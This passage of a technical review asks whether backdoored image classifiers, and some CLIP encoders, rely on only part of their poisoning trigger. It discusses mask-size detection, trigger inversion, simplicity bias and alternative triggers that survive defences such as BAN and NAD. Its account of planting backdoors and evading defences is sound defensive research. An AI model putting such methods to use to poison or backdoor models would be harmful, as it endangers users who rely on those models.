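The last two values are not far above the 5% that a random ranking would give. Even for WaNet on ResNet-18, where AUROC is above 95%, many of the smallest masks belong to clean images. Poisoned images usually have smaller masks than clean ones in these experiments, but how reliably depends on the architecture. A small mask alone is therefore often poor evidence that an image is poisoned.

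### Small images and no augmentation

Sixty of the 64 networks classified images of 32 by 32 pixels. The four ImageNet networks used 224 by 224 pixels and had an AUROC of practically 100%, so larger images alone don't seem to be an obstacle. But those four networks cover only two attacks.

Huang and colleagues also trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping, shifting or flipping training images, because augmentation can weaken attacks. Without it, a fixed trigger covers the same pixels in every image that contains it. The network can then rely on a few of those pixels, which may be harder when the trigger moves. The small masks could therefore be partly a result of this training setup.

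Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, retested mask size as a baseline for their own detector. They used ResNet-18 throughout, the architecture most favourable to mask size in the original experiments. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned images that the mask-size detector flagged, followed by the share of clean images, at a poisoning rate of 10%:

| Dataset | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
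|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% / 15.8% | 97.6% / 15.6% | 86.3% / 14.4% |
| German traffic signs | 91.1% / 19.3% | 46.2% / 19.9% | 3.1% / 18.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 46.2% / 17.6% | 87.4% / 17.5% | 57.7% / 15.1% |

The CIFAR-10 results agree well with the original ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, Li, Chen and colleagues trained with augmentation. AUROC averaged 73.7% over seven attacks and was 47.4% for BadNets, slightly worse than guessing. In the original experiments, AUROC for BadNets was 100% on the ImageNet subset, which also had 200 classes but was used without augmentation. Augmentation is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, but the image size also differed, and the settings that Huang and colleagues published for α cover images of 32 and 224 pixels, not 64.

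Augmentation can't explain the traffic-sign results, because the three attacks in the table were trained without it on that dataset. For WaNet, the detector flagged a smaller share of poisoned images than of clean ones. This version of WaNet was harder to learn from a few pixels, since for every poisoned image the training set contained two more warped images with correct labels. Blend had no such extra images, yet at a 5% poisoning rate the detector flagged 7.2% of its poisoned images and 19.8% of the clean ones. Clean traffic signs may also need only small masks, which would make the poisoned ones harder to detect.

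### When poisoned images have larger masks

*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) introduces an attack that fully reversed the difference in mask size, so its triggered CIFAR-10 images had larger masks than clean images. The two groups looked fairly separable, but a detector that flags small masks would flag the clean images.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in a follow-up by the original group, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, also found the reversal when they tested mask size on CLIP models. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a photograph and its caption receive similar vectors (long lists of numbers). It has no fixed classes, so the attacker plants a backdoor by pairing triggered images with captions that name the target, in this case a banana. The main dataset had 2.3 million image-caption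 pairs from the web, and poisoning 0.01% of them was enough for a patch trigger to work every time on a ResNet-50 encoder.

In these models, poisoned images tended to have larger masks, so Huang, Erfani and colleagues reversed the rule and flagged large masks. On ResNet-50, the reversed rule had an AUROC of 97.17% for the patch and 99.64% for Blend. The original rule would have scored about 3% and 0.4%. Results were similar on two other web datasets. In a clean-label attack on the main dataset, the AUROC was 48.68%, so mask size barely distinguished poisoned images from clean ones, although the trigger worked 95% of the time.

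Another test used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. With this encoder, whether images with the trigger had larger or smaller masks than clean ones depended on the trigger. The reversed rule scored 96.36% for Blend but only 8.40% for the patch trigger, so images with the patch trigger usually had smaller masks than clean ones, as in the original experiments. Several other triggers, including WaNet, worked on fewer than half of the test images with this encoder, so their scores are harder to interpret.

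The masks may be larger because they have to preserve a larger output. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten logits, while the ResNet-50 encoder outputs 1,024 numbers. Huang, Erfani and colleagues also found that poisoned images lie in sparse regions of CLIP's output space, far from most clean images. If masking moves such an image far from its original position in that space, the search has to keep more pixels to prevent this. A smaller part of the trigger might still be enough to make the model answer "banana". This explanation is untested, but it is consistent with the objective.

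Because of the reversal, detection accuracy is weaker evidence for the original claim. A detector that can flag either small or large masks only needs the two groups to differ in mask size, so its success doesn't show that triggers need few pixels. A defender who doesn't know the attack also can't be sure whether to flag small masks or large ones.

There seems to be no published test of mask size on vision transformers trained as ordinary classifiers. The closest recent evidence is about attention, which is how a transformer weights the patches of an image. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that different heads concentrate on different areas of clean images. When an image contained a conspicuous patch trigger, nearly all the heads concentrated on the trigger. When a faint trigger was blended over the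 whole image, some heads spread their attention across nearly all the patches and others concentrated on the most salient ones.

Huang, Li and colleagues attribute the blended trigger's effect to many faint patches acting together. This conflicts with the idea that a network uses only a small part of a full-image trigger, at least for this type of network and attack. However, attention maps show where a transformer takes information from, not how much of that information it needs, so some of the patches might have been enough without the rest.

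## Can part of a trigger do the work of the whole?

Pixels that are enough on a flat background may not be enough in a real photograph, so Huang and colleagues also tested the masked part of each trigger on ordinary images.

### Planting a backdoor with less of the trigger

For each poisoned training image, they turned the mask into a strict yes or no at the cut-off of 0.05 described earlier. They then built a new training image,

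x′ = m ⊙ x_b + (1 − m) ⊙ x,

where x_b is the poisoned image, x is the clean photograph behind it and m is the yes-or-no mask. The new image has the poisoned pixel where m is 1 and the clean pixel where m is 0. In a full-image attack such as Blend, about 40% of the pixels would still contain a trace of this simplified trigger, and the rest would be back to normal.

Attack success rates hardly fell for any attack when networks were trained on the simplified triggers instead of the originals, even though more than half of each full-image trigger was missing from the poisoned images. The rates for FC, SIG and WaNet rose slightly, but this means little because they had little room to rise. In the detection experiments, the original triggers of these three attacks already worked 99.6%, 99.8% and 98.4% of the time on the same architecture.

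But Huang and colleagues left out part of the trigger only during training, and used the full, original trigger at test time. Their experiment shows that an attacker can plant a working backdoor by training a network on part of a trigger. They didn't test whether a network trained on the whole trigger responds to only part of it.

Mixing poisoned and clean pixels creates new edges, especially if the trigger bends or recolours the picture, and a network could learn those edges instead of the trigger. One advantage of testing with the full trigger is that the full trigger doesn't contain these edges, so a network that relied on them alone would have failed the test.

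Each image also has its own mask, so if the kept pixels varied from image to image, the poisoned images together could still have contained the whole trigger. If each mask kept a random 40% of the pixels, for instance, each trigger pixel would appear in about 1,000 of 2,500 poisoned images, which is probably often enough for a network to learn the whole trigger.

Huang and colleagues compared the simplified triggers only with the originals. A random 40% of each trigger would have been a useful control. If it had worked as well as the simplified trigger, the experiment would show that the original triggers contain more than the model needs, but not that the masks had found the part that matters.

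### A detector that uses every pixel would also pass

Training on part of a trigger can give very different results from testing on part of it. Suppose a trigger brightens each of 100 pixels by 1 unit. Each pixel's brightness also varies from image to image, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single pixel is weak evidence of the trigger, because a rise of 1 unit is no larger than the ordinary variation.

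A detector that adds up all 100 pixels does much better. If we measure brightness from its usual level, the sum averages 0 on clean images and 100 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of √100 = 10. A threshold of 50 is five standard deviations from both averages, so the detector almost never makes a mistake.

If we restore the clean values of 64 pixels and leave the trigger in the other 36, the sum averages 36, which is 14 units, or 1.4 standard deviations, below the threshold. The detector fires on about 8% of these images.

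Suppose instead that someone trains a second detector on images in which only those 36 pixels carry the trigger. The other 64 don't help it detect the trigger, so it adds up just the 36. Its sum averages 0 on clean images and 36 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of √36 = 6. A threshold of 18 is three standard deviations from each average, so the detector catches 99.87% of triggered images. It does equally well on the full trigger, which contains the same 36 pixels.

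| Trigger in training | Pixels added up | Fires on the full trigger | Fires on the 36-pixel part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 pixels | 100 | Over 99.99% | 8% |
| 36 pixels | 36 | 99.87% | 99.87% |

Both detectors use every pixel that carried the trigger in training. The published experiment corresponds to the full-trigger column, where their success rates are almost the same. A learner that always uses all of the trigger it is given would therefore have produced the published result. Its dependence on the whole trigger is visible only in the 8%, and Huang and colleagues did not measure an equivalent figure.

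Whether a detector responds to part of a trigger also depends on its threshold. If the detector that adds up all 100 pixels had a threshold of 18 instead of 50, it would fire on about 96% of images with the 36-pixel part, but also on about 4% of clean images. It would then respond to part of the trigger, as the nine-pixel network described earlier does, while giving all 100 pixels the same weight.

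### The experiment that would decide it

To test how much of the trigger a network needs after training on all of it, one would keep the weights fixed and remove parts of the trigger from the test images. The gaps should again contain clean pixels, so that the real object is visible and its features compete with the remaining trigger.

It would help to test three cut-down versions of the trigger: the part the mask keeps, a random part of the same size, and the part the mask removes. If the kept part works and the removed part fails, the network depends on the kept part. If both work, the trigger is redundant, and the kept part is only one of several that are sufficient. If the random part works as well as the kept part, the particular pixels the mask keeps have no special importance.

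Varying the size of the part would also help. The detector with 100 pixels and a threshold of 50 fires on 8% of images when 36 trigger pixels remain, on 50% when 50 remain and on 92% when 64 remain, whichever pixels they are. If a network had learned just a few particular pixels, its success rate would depend only on whether those pixels were present.

It is hard to predict whether part of a trigger will activate a backdoor. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a face-recognition attack that uses two triggers. The backdoor worked 99.95% of the time with both triggers present but only 1.2% of the time with one.

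Two related experiments changed the trigger after training. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that attack success is sensitive to the trigger's position and pixel values. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) presents a later version of the test, with a three-by-three black and grey square, and reaches the same conclusion. These results count against the idea that any trace of a trigger is enough. They are weaker evidence of how many pixels a network uses, since moving the square would also defeat a network that had learned just one of its pixels at a fixed place.

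### Smaller triggers recovered from trained networks

Recovered triggers are closer to the evidence we need, because they come from networks that learned the full trigger. Wang and colleagues built Neural Cleanse to search for the smallest pattern that makes a network put nearly all images in one class. They ran it on six backdoored networks, and every recovered trigger worked more than 97.5% of the time and had a smaller mask than the planted trigger.

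Wang and colleagues also picked out the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activity differed most between clean and triggered images. The attack still worked when they set all the other neurons in that layer to zero. The last column below shows how much the recovered trigger increased the average activation of these neurons, as a share of the increase the planted trigger caused. It is calculated from the average activations they report.

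| Network | Planted size | Recovered size | Recovered size as a share of planted | Increase in activation as a share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 92% | 87% |
| Faces, YouTube | 25 | 22.8 | 91% | 84% |
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 75% | 85% |
| Faces, PubFig | 576 | 171.1 | 30% | 68% |
| Faces, Trojan watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% | 45% |
| Faces, Trojan square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% | 40% |

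In the Trojan square network, a pattern one-eleventh the size of the planted trigger was enough to change the class, but it caused only 40% of the planted trigger's increase in activation. The smaller pattern could replace the planted trigger because the planted trigger had a stronger effect than the classification required. If the network had learned to respond only to a small part of its trigger, the smaller pattern should have excited the neurons about as much as the full one.

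The comparison is imperfect because a recovered trigger is not simply a piece of the planted one. In the four networks with BadNets triggers, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted white square, but in the networks that handle colour images it had many non-white pixels. In the two Trojan networks, its location was different too. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Trojan attack designing its trigger to excite particular neurons. They think the side effects on other neurons allow a wider range of patterns to set off the backdoor.

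A search that can choose colours can also make up for missing pixels by changing the remaining ones more. In the 100-pixel example, raising 50 pixels by 2 units each gives the same sum as the full trigger. The search would return a trigger half the size of the original, even though the detector uses all 100 pixels equally.

### One planted trigger, many working ones

The search can also return different triggers for the same network. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a single three-by-three trigger in a CIFAR-10 network and repeated the search from different random starting points. The results formed a continuous set of patterns, many of which worked more often than the original. Qiao and colleagues concluded that the network had generalised from the one trigger in its training data to a range of triggers.

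A common way to remove a backdoor is to retrain the network on triggered images with their correct labels. When Qiao and colleagues did this with a single recovered trigger, the original trigger's success rate afterwards was between 2.4% and 51.4%. When they used the whole range of recovered triggers, it was between 1.2% and 5.9%. A single recovered trigger therefore doesn't reliably show everything the network responds to.

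Sun and Kolter, in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, recovered triggers from one clean image at a time. Their patterns resembled the planted triggers in colour, and in position when that was fixed, but not in exact form. In three of four networks, the recovered patterns worked more often than the planted triggers. The difference was clearest in a network whose planted trigger was a randomly placed square of 900 pixels. The planted square worked 54% of the time. The recovered patterns worked 88.2% of the time, even though they changed the image less than half as much, measured by the Euclidean distance between the clean and altered images.

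In the fourth network, the planted trigger was a coloured polygon that worked every time. The recovered patterns changed the image at most about a fifth as much and still worked 88% of the time. Neither network can have needed the full strength of its trigger. But Sun and Kolter's patterns may spread faint changes over many pixels, so their results are better evidence about how strong a trigger needs to be than about how many pixels it needs to cover.

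A pattern that works as a trigger can also resemble the planted one in just one respect. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, planted a square of random colours as the trigger in a network that sorted photographs into five classes. The square worked 72.6% of the time, and an alternative trigger that looked very different but was the same size worked 89.2% of the time. In further tests with triggers of various colours, the patterns they extracted from the networks mostly had colours related to those of the planted trigger.

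The networks may therefore have learned the trigger's colours more thoroughly than their arrangement. That would be a kind of partial use, but a pixel mask can't show it. If a network responded to a patch of the right colour wherever it appeared, the mask would only mark the patch.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether alternative triggers depend on the poisoning, since specially designed patches can fool ordinary networks too. In a study with 15 participants, the alternative triggers people made with the team's method worked 97% of the time on poisoned networks and 6% of the time on clean ones. Most of that success must therefore come from the backdoor rather than a general weakness of image classifiers.

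Most of this evidence comes from patches. Wang, Mei and colleagues report in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that recovery methods that assume a fixed pattern of pixels fail on triggers such as changes of style. So we can learn little from these methods about Nashville or DFST, two of the full-image attacks for which Huang and colleagues found small masks.

### A backdoor direction inside the network

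Abad and colleagues propose an explanation for why such different patterns set off the same backdoor. They look at a network's features, the list of numbers it computes from an image just before its last layer. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so an image's features are a point in 512-dimensional space.

To find out what the trigger does in this space, they take a set of correctly classified images and calculate their average features, once without the trigger (μ_clean) and once with it (μ_trig). The backdoor direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

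d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖.

The last layer calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of the features, so moving the features along d changes each score at a constant rate. Abad and colleagues found that the target class's score rises strongly, while the other scores change little.

They then skipped the trigger altogether and moved the features of clean images directly. If φ(x) stands for the features of a clean image and s for the distance that the trigger would move them, the new features are

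φ(x) + αsd,

where α is the fraction of that distance. For a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets patch, the average probability of the target class over 100 images was about 7% at α = 0. It reached roughly 90% at α = 0.6 and nearly 100% at α = 1. Between about 0.3 and 0.7, images differed a lot in how strongly they responded.

On average, then, about 60% of the trigger's effect on the features was enough for the network to predict the target class with fairly high confidence. If the nine pixels of the patch contributed equally and their effects added up, six of them would cause 67% of the shift, which would usually be enough. Part of a trigger could therefore work even if the network had learned the whole trigger. Real contributions are probably less even, though, and Abad and colleagues report this measurement for only one network and a small patch.

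"Using part of the trigger" can therefore mean that a network needs only part of the shift to choose the target class, or that some pixels contribute nothing to the shift. The simplified-trigger test measures neither, and the recovered triggers mainly support the first meaning.

The direction d also helps explain why alternative triggers exist. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and many different changes to them, including the planted trigger, can move the features the same way along d. A defence that teaches the network to ignore the planted trigger may therefore leave other triggers working.

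Abad and colleagues tested this by searching for small changes to an image that push its features along d as well as towards the target class. They state that such alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time after defences have suppressed the original. Their detailed CIFAR-10 results for two published defences are somewhat lower:

| Defence | Original trigger after the defence | Alternative triggers after the defence |
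|---|---|---|
| BAN | 9–21% | 74–87% |
| NAD | 8–10% | 63–85% |

BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate a clean network's internal attention maps. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Both defences therefore came close to disabling the original trigger, but did not disable the alternatives.

At least some of these alternative triggers may work without relying on the backdoor. The search makes a new one for every image, and small changes tailored to one image can also push clean networks into a chosen class. Abad and colleagues checked that the planted triggers don't work on clean networks, but don't report running the search on them. An ordinary search that aimed only at the target class, without using d, also succeeded more than 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 networks for three of the four backdoors. We therefore can't tell how much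 of the alternatives' success depends on the backdoor. The triggers that Sun and colleagues studied are better evidence that alternatives exist, because each works on many images and the study included clean networks as a control.

The backdoor direction could still improve the test of partial use. One could add only the part of the trigger kept by the mask to clean photographs, measure how far the features move along d, and then do the same with the discarded part. If a network doesn't use most of a full-image trigger, the discarded 60% of the image should barely move the features. If the discarded part causes a substantial share of the shift, the network has learned more of the trigger than one would infer from the small masks.

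## Why would a trigger need fewer cues than an object?

Huang and colleagues conjectured that backdoor correlations are simpler than natural ones, but they didn't work out why. Research on shortcuts suggests a possible reason. A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, whereas horses differ in pose, colour and setting. The trigger also predicts its label almost perfectly, and its pixels are redundant, so the network needs only a few cues to classify the poisoned images correctly. Once its error on those images is close to zero, training has little left to correct, and the network doesn't learn the remaining cues.

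If every step held, the argument would explain why a network ignores both the object and most of the trigger, but the evidence supports some steps much better than others.

### A fixed pattern with a reliable label

A single weighted sum of pixel values can detect the patch in the CIFAR-10 example, with positive weights on its white pixels and negative weights on its black ones, because the pattern is always in the same corner. No such sum works well for horses, because a pixel that shows a brown flank in one photograph can show grass in another.

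In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, triggers that change from image to image didn't have larger masks than fixed ones, which suggests that sameness isn't what makes masks small. On the CIFAR-10 training set, detection by mask size had an average AUROC of 97.97% for Dynamic, which gives each picture its own trigger, and 94.03% for the fixed BadNets patch. On the ImageNet subset, it had 100% for ISSBA, which also varies its pattern. The varying triggers may still share something a network can learn, such as an unnatural texture, but they don't have to match pixel for pixel.

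Consistency seems to matter more in clean-label attacks. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) reports that existing per-image triggers mostly fail in these attacks because they are less effective than the features of the true class. According to *Checkerboard* (2026), a fixed clean-label trigger has to shift the network's features distinctively and consistently.

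In the CIFAR-10 example, the patch predicts "airplane" perfectly in the training data, but it appears on only a third of the 7,500 images that now have that label. The network has to recognise the other 5,000 by their real features, which are also good predictors. High reliability therefore doesn't explain why a network would find a trigger easier than an object.

### Simplicity bias

A better explanation might be that networks learn simple cues rather than complex ones even when both are equally reliable. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which they controlled how many linear pieces a decision boundary needs.

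The simplest cue is linear. It is a single number between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one cut at zero separates the classes. A "slab" cue is also a single number, but the two classes alternate along the number line, so separating five slabs takes four cuts. In one dataset, each example has 50 numbers, made up of one linear cue and 49 five-slab cues. Any one of these cues is enough to predict the label perfectly.

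Shah and colleagues tested which cues a trained network used by scrambling them, replacing a cue's value with one from a randomly chosen example. This keeps the usual range of values but breaks the link with the label. Scrambling only the linear cue reduced the network's AUC to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Scrambling all the slab cues at once left the AUC at 1.0 and hardly changed the network's raw scores. The slabs were learnable, since networks trained without the linear cue reached 100% accuracy. Even with 249 complex cues and one simple one, the network still used only the simple one.

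Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images. They placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing a 0 with an automobile and a 1 with a truck. Four convolutional architectures learned to classify these images perfectly from the digit alone, and scrambling the photographs had no effect. The photographs were informative, since GoogLeNet could use them to tell automobiles from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

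The networks used the simple cue even when it was less reliable. In another dataset, the linear cue could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each seven-slab cue could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the linear cue and got about 95% of test examples right.

These experiments are good evidence that a network can ignore an informative photograph when a simpler pattern is available. But the digit is on every training image, whereas a trigger is on only a small share of them. The digit and the photograph also always indicate the same label, while in a dirty-label attack the object and the trigger indicate different labels. And Shah and colleagues counted linear pieces only for the artificial cues. They assumed, reasonably, that digits are simpler than photographs, and didn't measure any triggers.

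There is also a gap between a simple boundary and a small number of pixels. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias as dependence on a few directions in the space of inputs, where each direction is a weighted sum of pixels. Their definition involves mixing two images, x₁ and x₂:

f(Px₁ + P⊥x₂) ≈ f(x₁).

Here P keeps the part of an image that lies along the few directions, and P⊥ keeps the rest. If the output follows x₁, the network ignores the part P⊥ keeps. Morwani and colleagues also require that a second network can classify well from that part, since ignoring useless information would not be a bias.

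A very wide network with one hidden layer provably ends up relying on a single linear feature, even if any number of nonlinear features could also separate the classes. The proof assumes that the features are independent within each class and that training converges. Researchers have also found this kind of dependence in networks trained on real photographs.

However, a single direction can give weight to every pixel, as in the weighted sum that detects a blended cartoon. Simplicity bias may therefore explain why a network relies on a trigger rather than an object, but it doesn't imply that the network uses only a small part of the trigger.

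### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They generated data from two hidden values. The sign of the "core" value matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the "shortcut" value did so no more often. They multiplied each value by an amplification factor and spread it over 100 input numbers. A larger factor represents a cue that is stronger or repeated more often. They compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, which weights each cue according to its reliability.

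When both cues were equally reliable, networks relied too much on the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the other cue, they relied too much on it even though it was right only 85% of the time. Linear models showed little of this bias. A single hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity was enough to produce it, and deeper networks were more biased. Hermann and colleagues also derived the difference between linear and nonlinear networks mathematically, for wide two-layer networks and with some approximations.

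In an image version, the two cues were the colours of a circle and a square. A ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable cue. The effect also appeared in photographs of birds against land or water. When Hermann and colleagues shrank the background or removed its colour, networks classified birds on misleading backgrounds more accurately.

These results support the idea that redundancy makes a trigger easy to learn. A cartoon blended over the whole image is highly available because it repeats the same evidence at hundreds of pixels. But a network that benefits from the cartoon's size must be responding to many of those pixels rather than only a few.

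Size favours the object over a small patch, since a horse covers far more than nine pixels. The patch's advantage would have to come from something else, such as strong contrast or the small amount of processing needed to detect it. Hermann and colleagues study this second possibility as "nesting". They passed a cue through several layers of a random network before it reached the input, so a classifier had to undo those layers to recover it. Networks favoured the less nested cue. An object's class seems deeply nested, because pose, lighting and distance all affect how the object appears in pixels, while a pasted patch is hardly nested. That is a plausible reason for a patch to be easier to learn than an object, although Hermann and colleagues didn't test triggers.

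### What happens when the error runs out

The last step of the argument depends on how networks learn from their errors. For two classes, the usual training loss on an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the score in favour of the correct label. The size of the correction that the example produces is

1 / (1 + eᵐ).

This is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller. Once some cues have made the network confident about a poisoned image, that image has little further effect on training.

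In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) studied how this affects the remaining cues. Their toy example began with two curved classes of points that only a curved boundary could separate. When they shifted the classes slightly so that a straight boundary just fit between them, a network with 500 hidden units used only the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser didn't change this.

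They also proved a general result for two features that occur together in the data. If s₁ and s₂ are the features' strengths, with s₁² > s₂², and z₂* is the network's response to the weaker feature at the end of training, then

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0.

Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the final response to the weaker one. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training, but the experiments extend to ordinary convolutional networks.

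When trigger pixels always occur together, learning some of them doesn't necessarily stop a network from learning the rest. Suppose a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero, and we look only at what it learns from poisoned images. At each step, the update to a pixel's weight is proportional to the remaining error multiplied by the amount the trigger adds to that pixel. Two pixels that the trigger changes by the same amount therefore get equal updates, and their weights are still equal when the error reaches zero and learning stops.

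If the trigger brightens one pixel by 30 levels and another by 10, the two pixels' weights stay in a ratio of 3 to 1 throughout training. Each pixel's contribution is its weight multiplied by its change, so the contributions are in a ratio of 9 to 1. The fainter pixel therefore has little influence from the first step, and the shrinking of the error during training is not the cause. Pezeshki and colleagues treat a feature as a direction rather than a pixel, so pixels that always change together belong to the same feature.

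This suggests a more modest form of partial use. If a trigger has uneven contrast, its boldest pixels will have most of the influence, and a mask with a fixed penalty per pixel will tend to keep them. Real networks may rely on the pixels more unevenly than the linear classifier does, since nonlinearity and depth increased the preference for available cues in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

Starvation may also only delay learning. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that adds a shallow branch to a network so that this branch fits the trigger first. The main branch then has little error left from which to learn the trigger. But according to the paper, the main branch will eventually memorise the trigger too unless something else prevents it. If the same applies to cues within a single network, a model trained for a long time would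 be less likely to use only part of its trigger.

### How strong does a rare trigger have to be?

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, study a model simple enough to solve exactly. They replace the photographs with two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class, with centres at μ and −μ. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one cloud, moves each of them a distance α in a fixed direction v, and gives them the other cloud's label. Here α is the strength of the trigger. The network is a single neuron,

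f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c,

and the sign of f decides the class. The term wᵀx is an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs. The term uᵀx is another weighted sum, which the neuron squares, and β controls how much the squared term matters.

If β is zero, the neuron is a linear classifier. This represents a network with frozen features, where training adjusts only the final weighted sum. The neuron's weight on the trigger direction is then proportional to πα, because it depends on how many points the attacker moved and how far. A triggered test point lies a distance α along that direction, so the trigger changes the neuron's output in proportion to πα × α = πα².

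With feature learning, u points along the trigger, after an adjustment for how much the data vary in each direction. The coefficient β is then proportional to πα², and the squared term for a triggered point is proportional to α², so the trigger's effect on the output is proportional to πα⁴. Squaring helps the attacker because it widens the gap between clean points, which have small values along u, and triggered points, which have large ones.

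To keep the attack success rate the same when π falls, the attacker has to make α larger:

| | Frozen features | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the trigger on the output | πα² | πα⁴ |
| Required trigger strength | π^(−1/2) | π^(−1/4) |
| Increase in strength if poisoning falls 100-fold | 10 times | About 3.2 times |

These rules hold when only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned and the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes. The attack's success rate has the same upper limit in both cases, and that limit is below 100%. If each cloud's centre lies 1.5 standard deviations from the boundary, the neuron classifies 93.3% of clean points correctly, and the limit is about 98.5%.

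Seddik and Seddik checked the rules on data modelled on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, and measured exponents close to −1/2 and −1/4. They drew the data from bell-shaped distributions fitted to the images, so the result confirms the algebra more than it tests the theory on real pictures. In a more relevant experiment, they trained a neural network with and without feature learning, and it needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate when it could learn features.

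The results include a rare comparison of a trigger and objects under the same linear boundary. At a 5% poisoning rate, the linear model told CIFAR-10 ships from birds only 65% of the time, but the strongest trigger worked every time. However, the attacker chooses the trigger's strength, and the weakest trigger tested worked only 50% of the time at the same poisoning rate.

The theory is limited to two classes, unlimited data, squared error and a single neuron, with u fixed in advance. When Seddik and Seddik trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger direction was 95% of the maximum for a moderate trigger and 64% for a very strong one. They leave hidden layers with other activations, finite training sets and learned directions to future work. The theory also describes only the end of training, not the order in which a network learns its cues. In the theory, the attacker changes the labels,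 so the object always contradicts the label of a poisoned point.

The theory explains why backdoors are easy to plant, but it doesn't predict that a model will use only part of the trigger. If all pixels are equally noisy, u gives each pixel a weight proportional to how much the trigger changes it, so the neuron uses the entire trigger. Suppose a backdoor with a uniform trigger works 98.5% of the time, and someone removes 60% of the trigger from the test images. The weighted sum falls to 40% of its full value, and the squared term to 16%. Seddik and Seddik's formula then gives a success rate of only about 18%. A backdoor can therefore be easy to learn and still depend on most of its trigger, as with the 100-pixel detector in the previous section.

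### Do the labels force the network to ignore the object?

A dirty-label attack pushes the network to ignore the object, whether the trigger is simple or complicated. The attacker labels a horse with the patch "airplane", so the horse's legs and mane are evidence against the label. The network can reduce its error on such images only if the trigger overrides the object.

The attack success rate is in effect a scrambling test like that of Shah and colleagues, because it measures whether the output stays the same when the trigger remains and the object varies. A dirty-label attack trains the network to pass this test, so passing it reveals little about which cues the network tends to use when several predict the label. Clean-label attacks are more informative because the object and the trigger both match the label, like the photograph and the digit in the stacked images, so the network could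 rely on either.

With ordinary triggers, networks mostly rely on the object. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) restricted the BadNets attack to correctly labelled images. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class. The paper attributes the low success rate to the images' content, which already accounts for the label. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives a similar reason for text classifiers.

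This seems to contradict simplicity bias, since a fixed patch is surely simpler than a bird, but the patch is also much rarer. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which coined the term "gradient starvation", analyses a class in which one cue is present in every example and another in only some, and finds that the frequent cue starves the rare one of gradient. In a clean-label attack, every image of the target class shows the object but only some contain the trigger, so the object's features can starve the trigger. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the simple cue in every example. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a clean-label attack that does the same, changing one pixel in every image of the target class to force the network to use it.

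Attackers can also make the object less useful for predicting the label. Tsipras and colleagues used a generative model to blend the poisoned images towards another class, or added small adversarial changes that make an image hard to classify. The labels still looked correct to people, but the backdoor now worked. The method in *Wicked Oddities* (2024) instead puts the trigger on images that are already hard to classify. In both cases, the network relies more on the trigger when the object is less useful. This supports the label-based explanation, but it could also happen if the network uses the easiest cue for each image.

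A clean-label attack can succeed with little poisoning if the trigger is strong enough. *Narcissus* (2022) poisoned 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in CIFAR-10. The attacker designs the trigger using representative examples of the target class, so the trigger may work because it resembles the class's real features. If so, the attack's success is not evidence that triggers are simpler than objects.

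The mask results of Huang and colleagues also show that conflict between object and label can't be the only cause of small masks. Three of their eleven CIFAR-10 attacks (CL, FC and SIG) come from the clean-label literature, and mask size should detect these poorly if label conflict were the only cause. Its AUROC on the training set averaged 98.3% for these three and 94.5% for the other eight.

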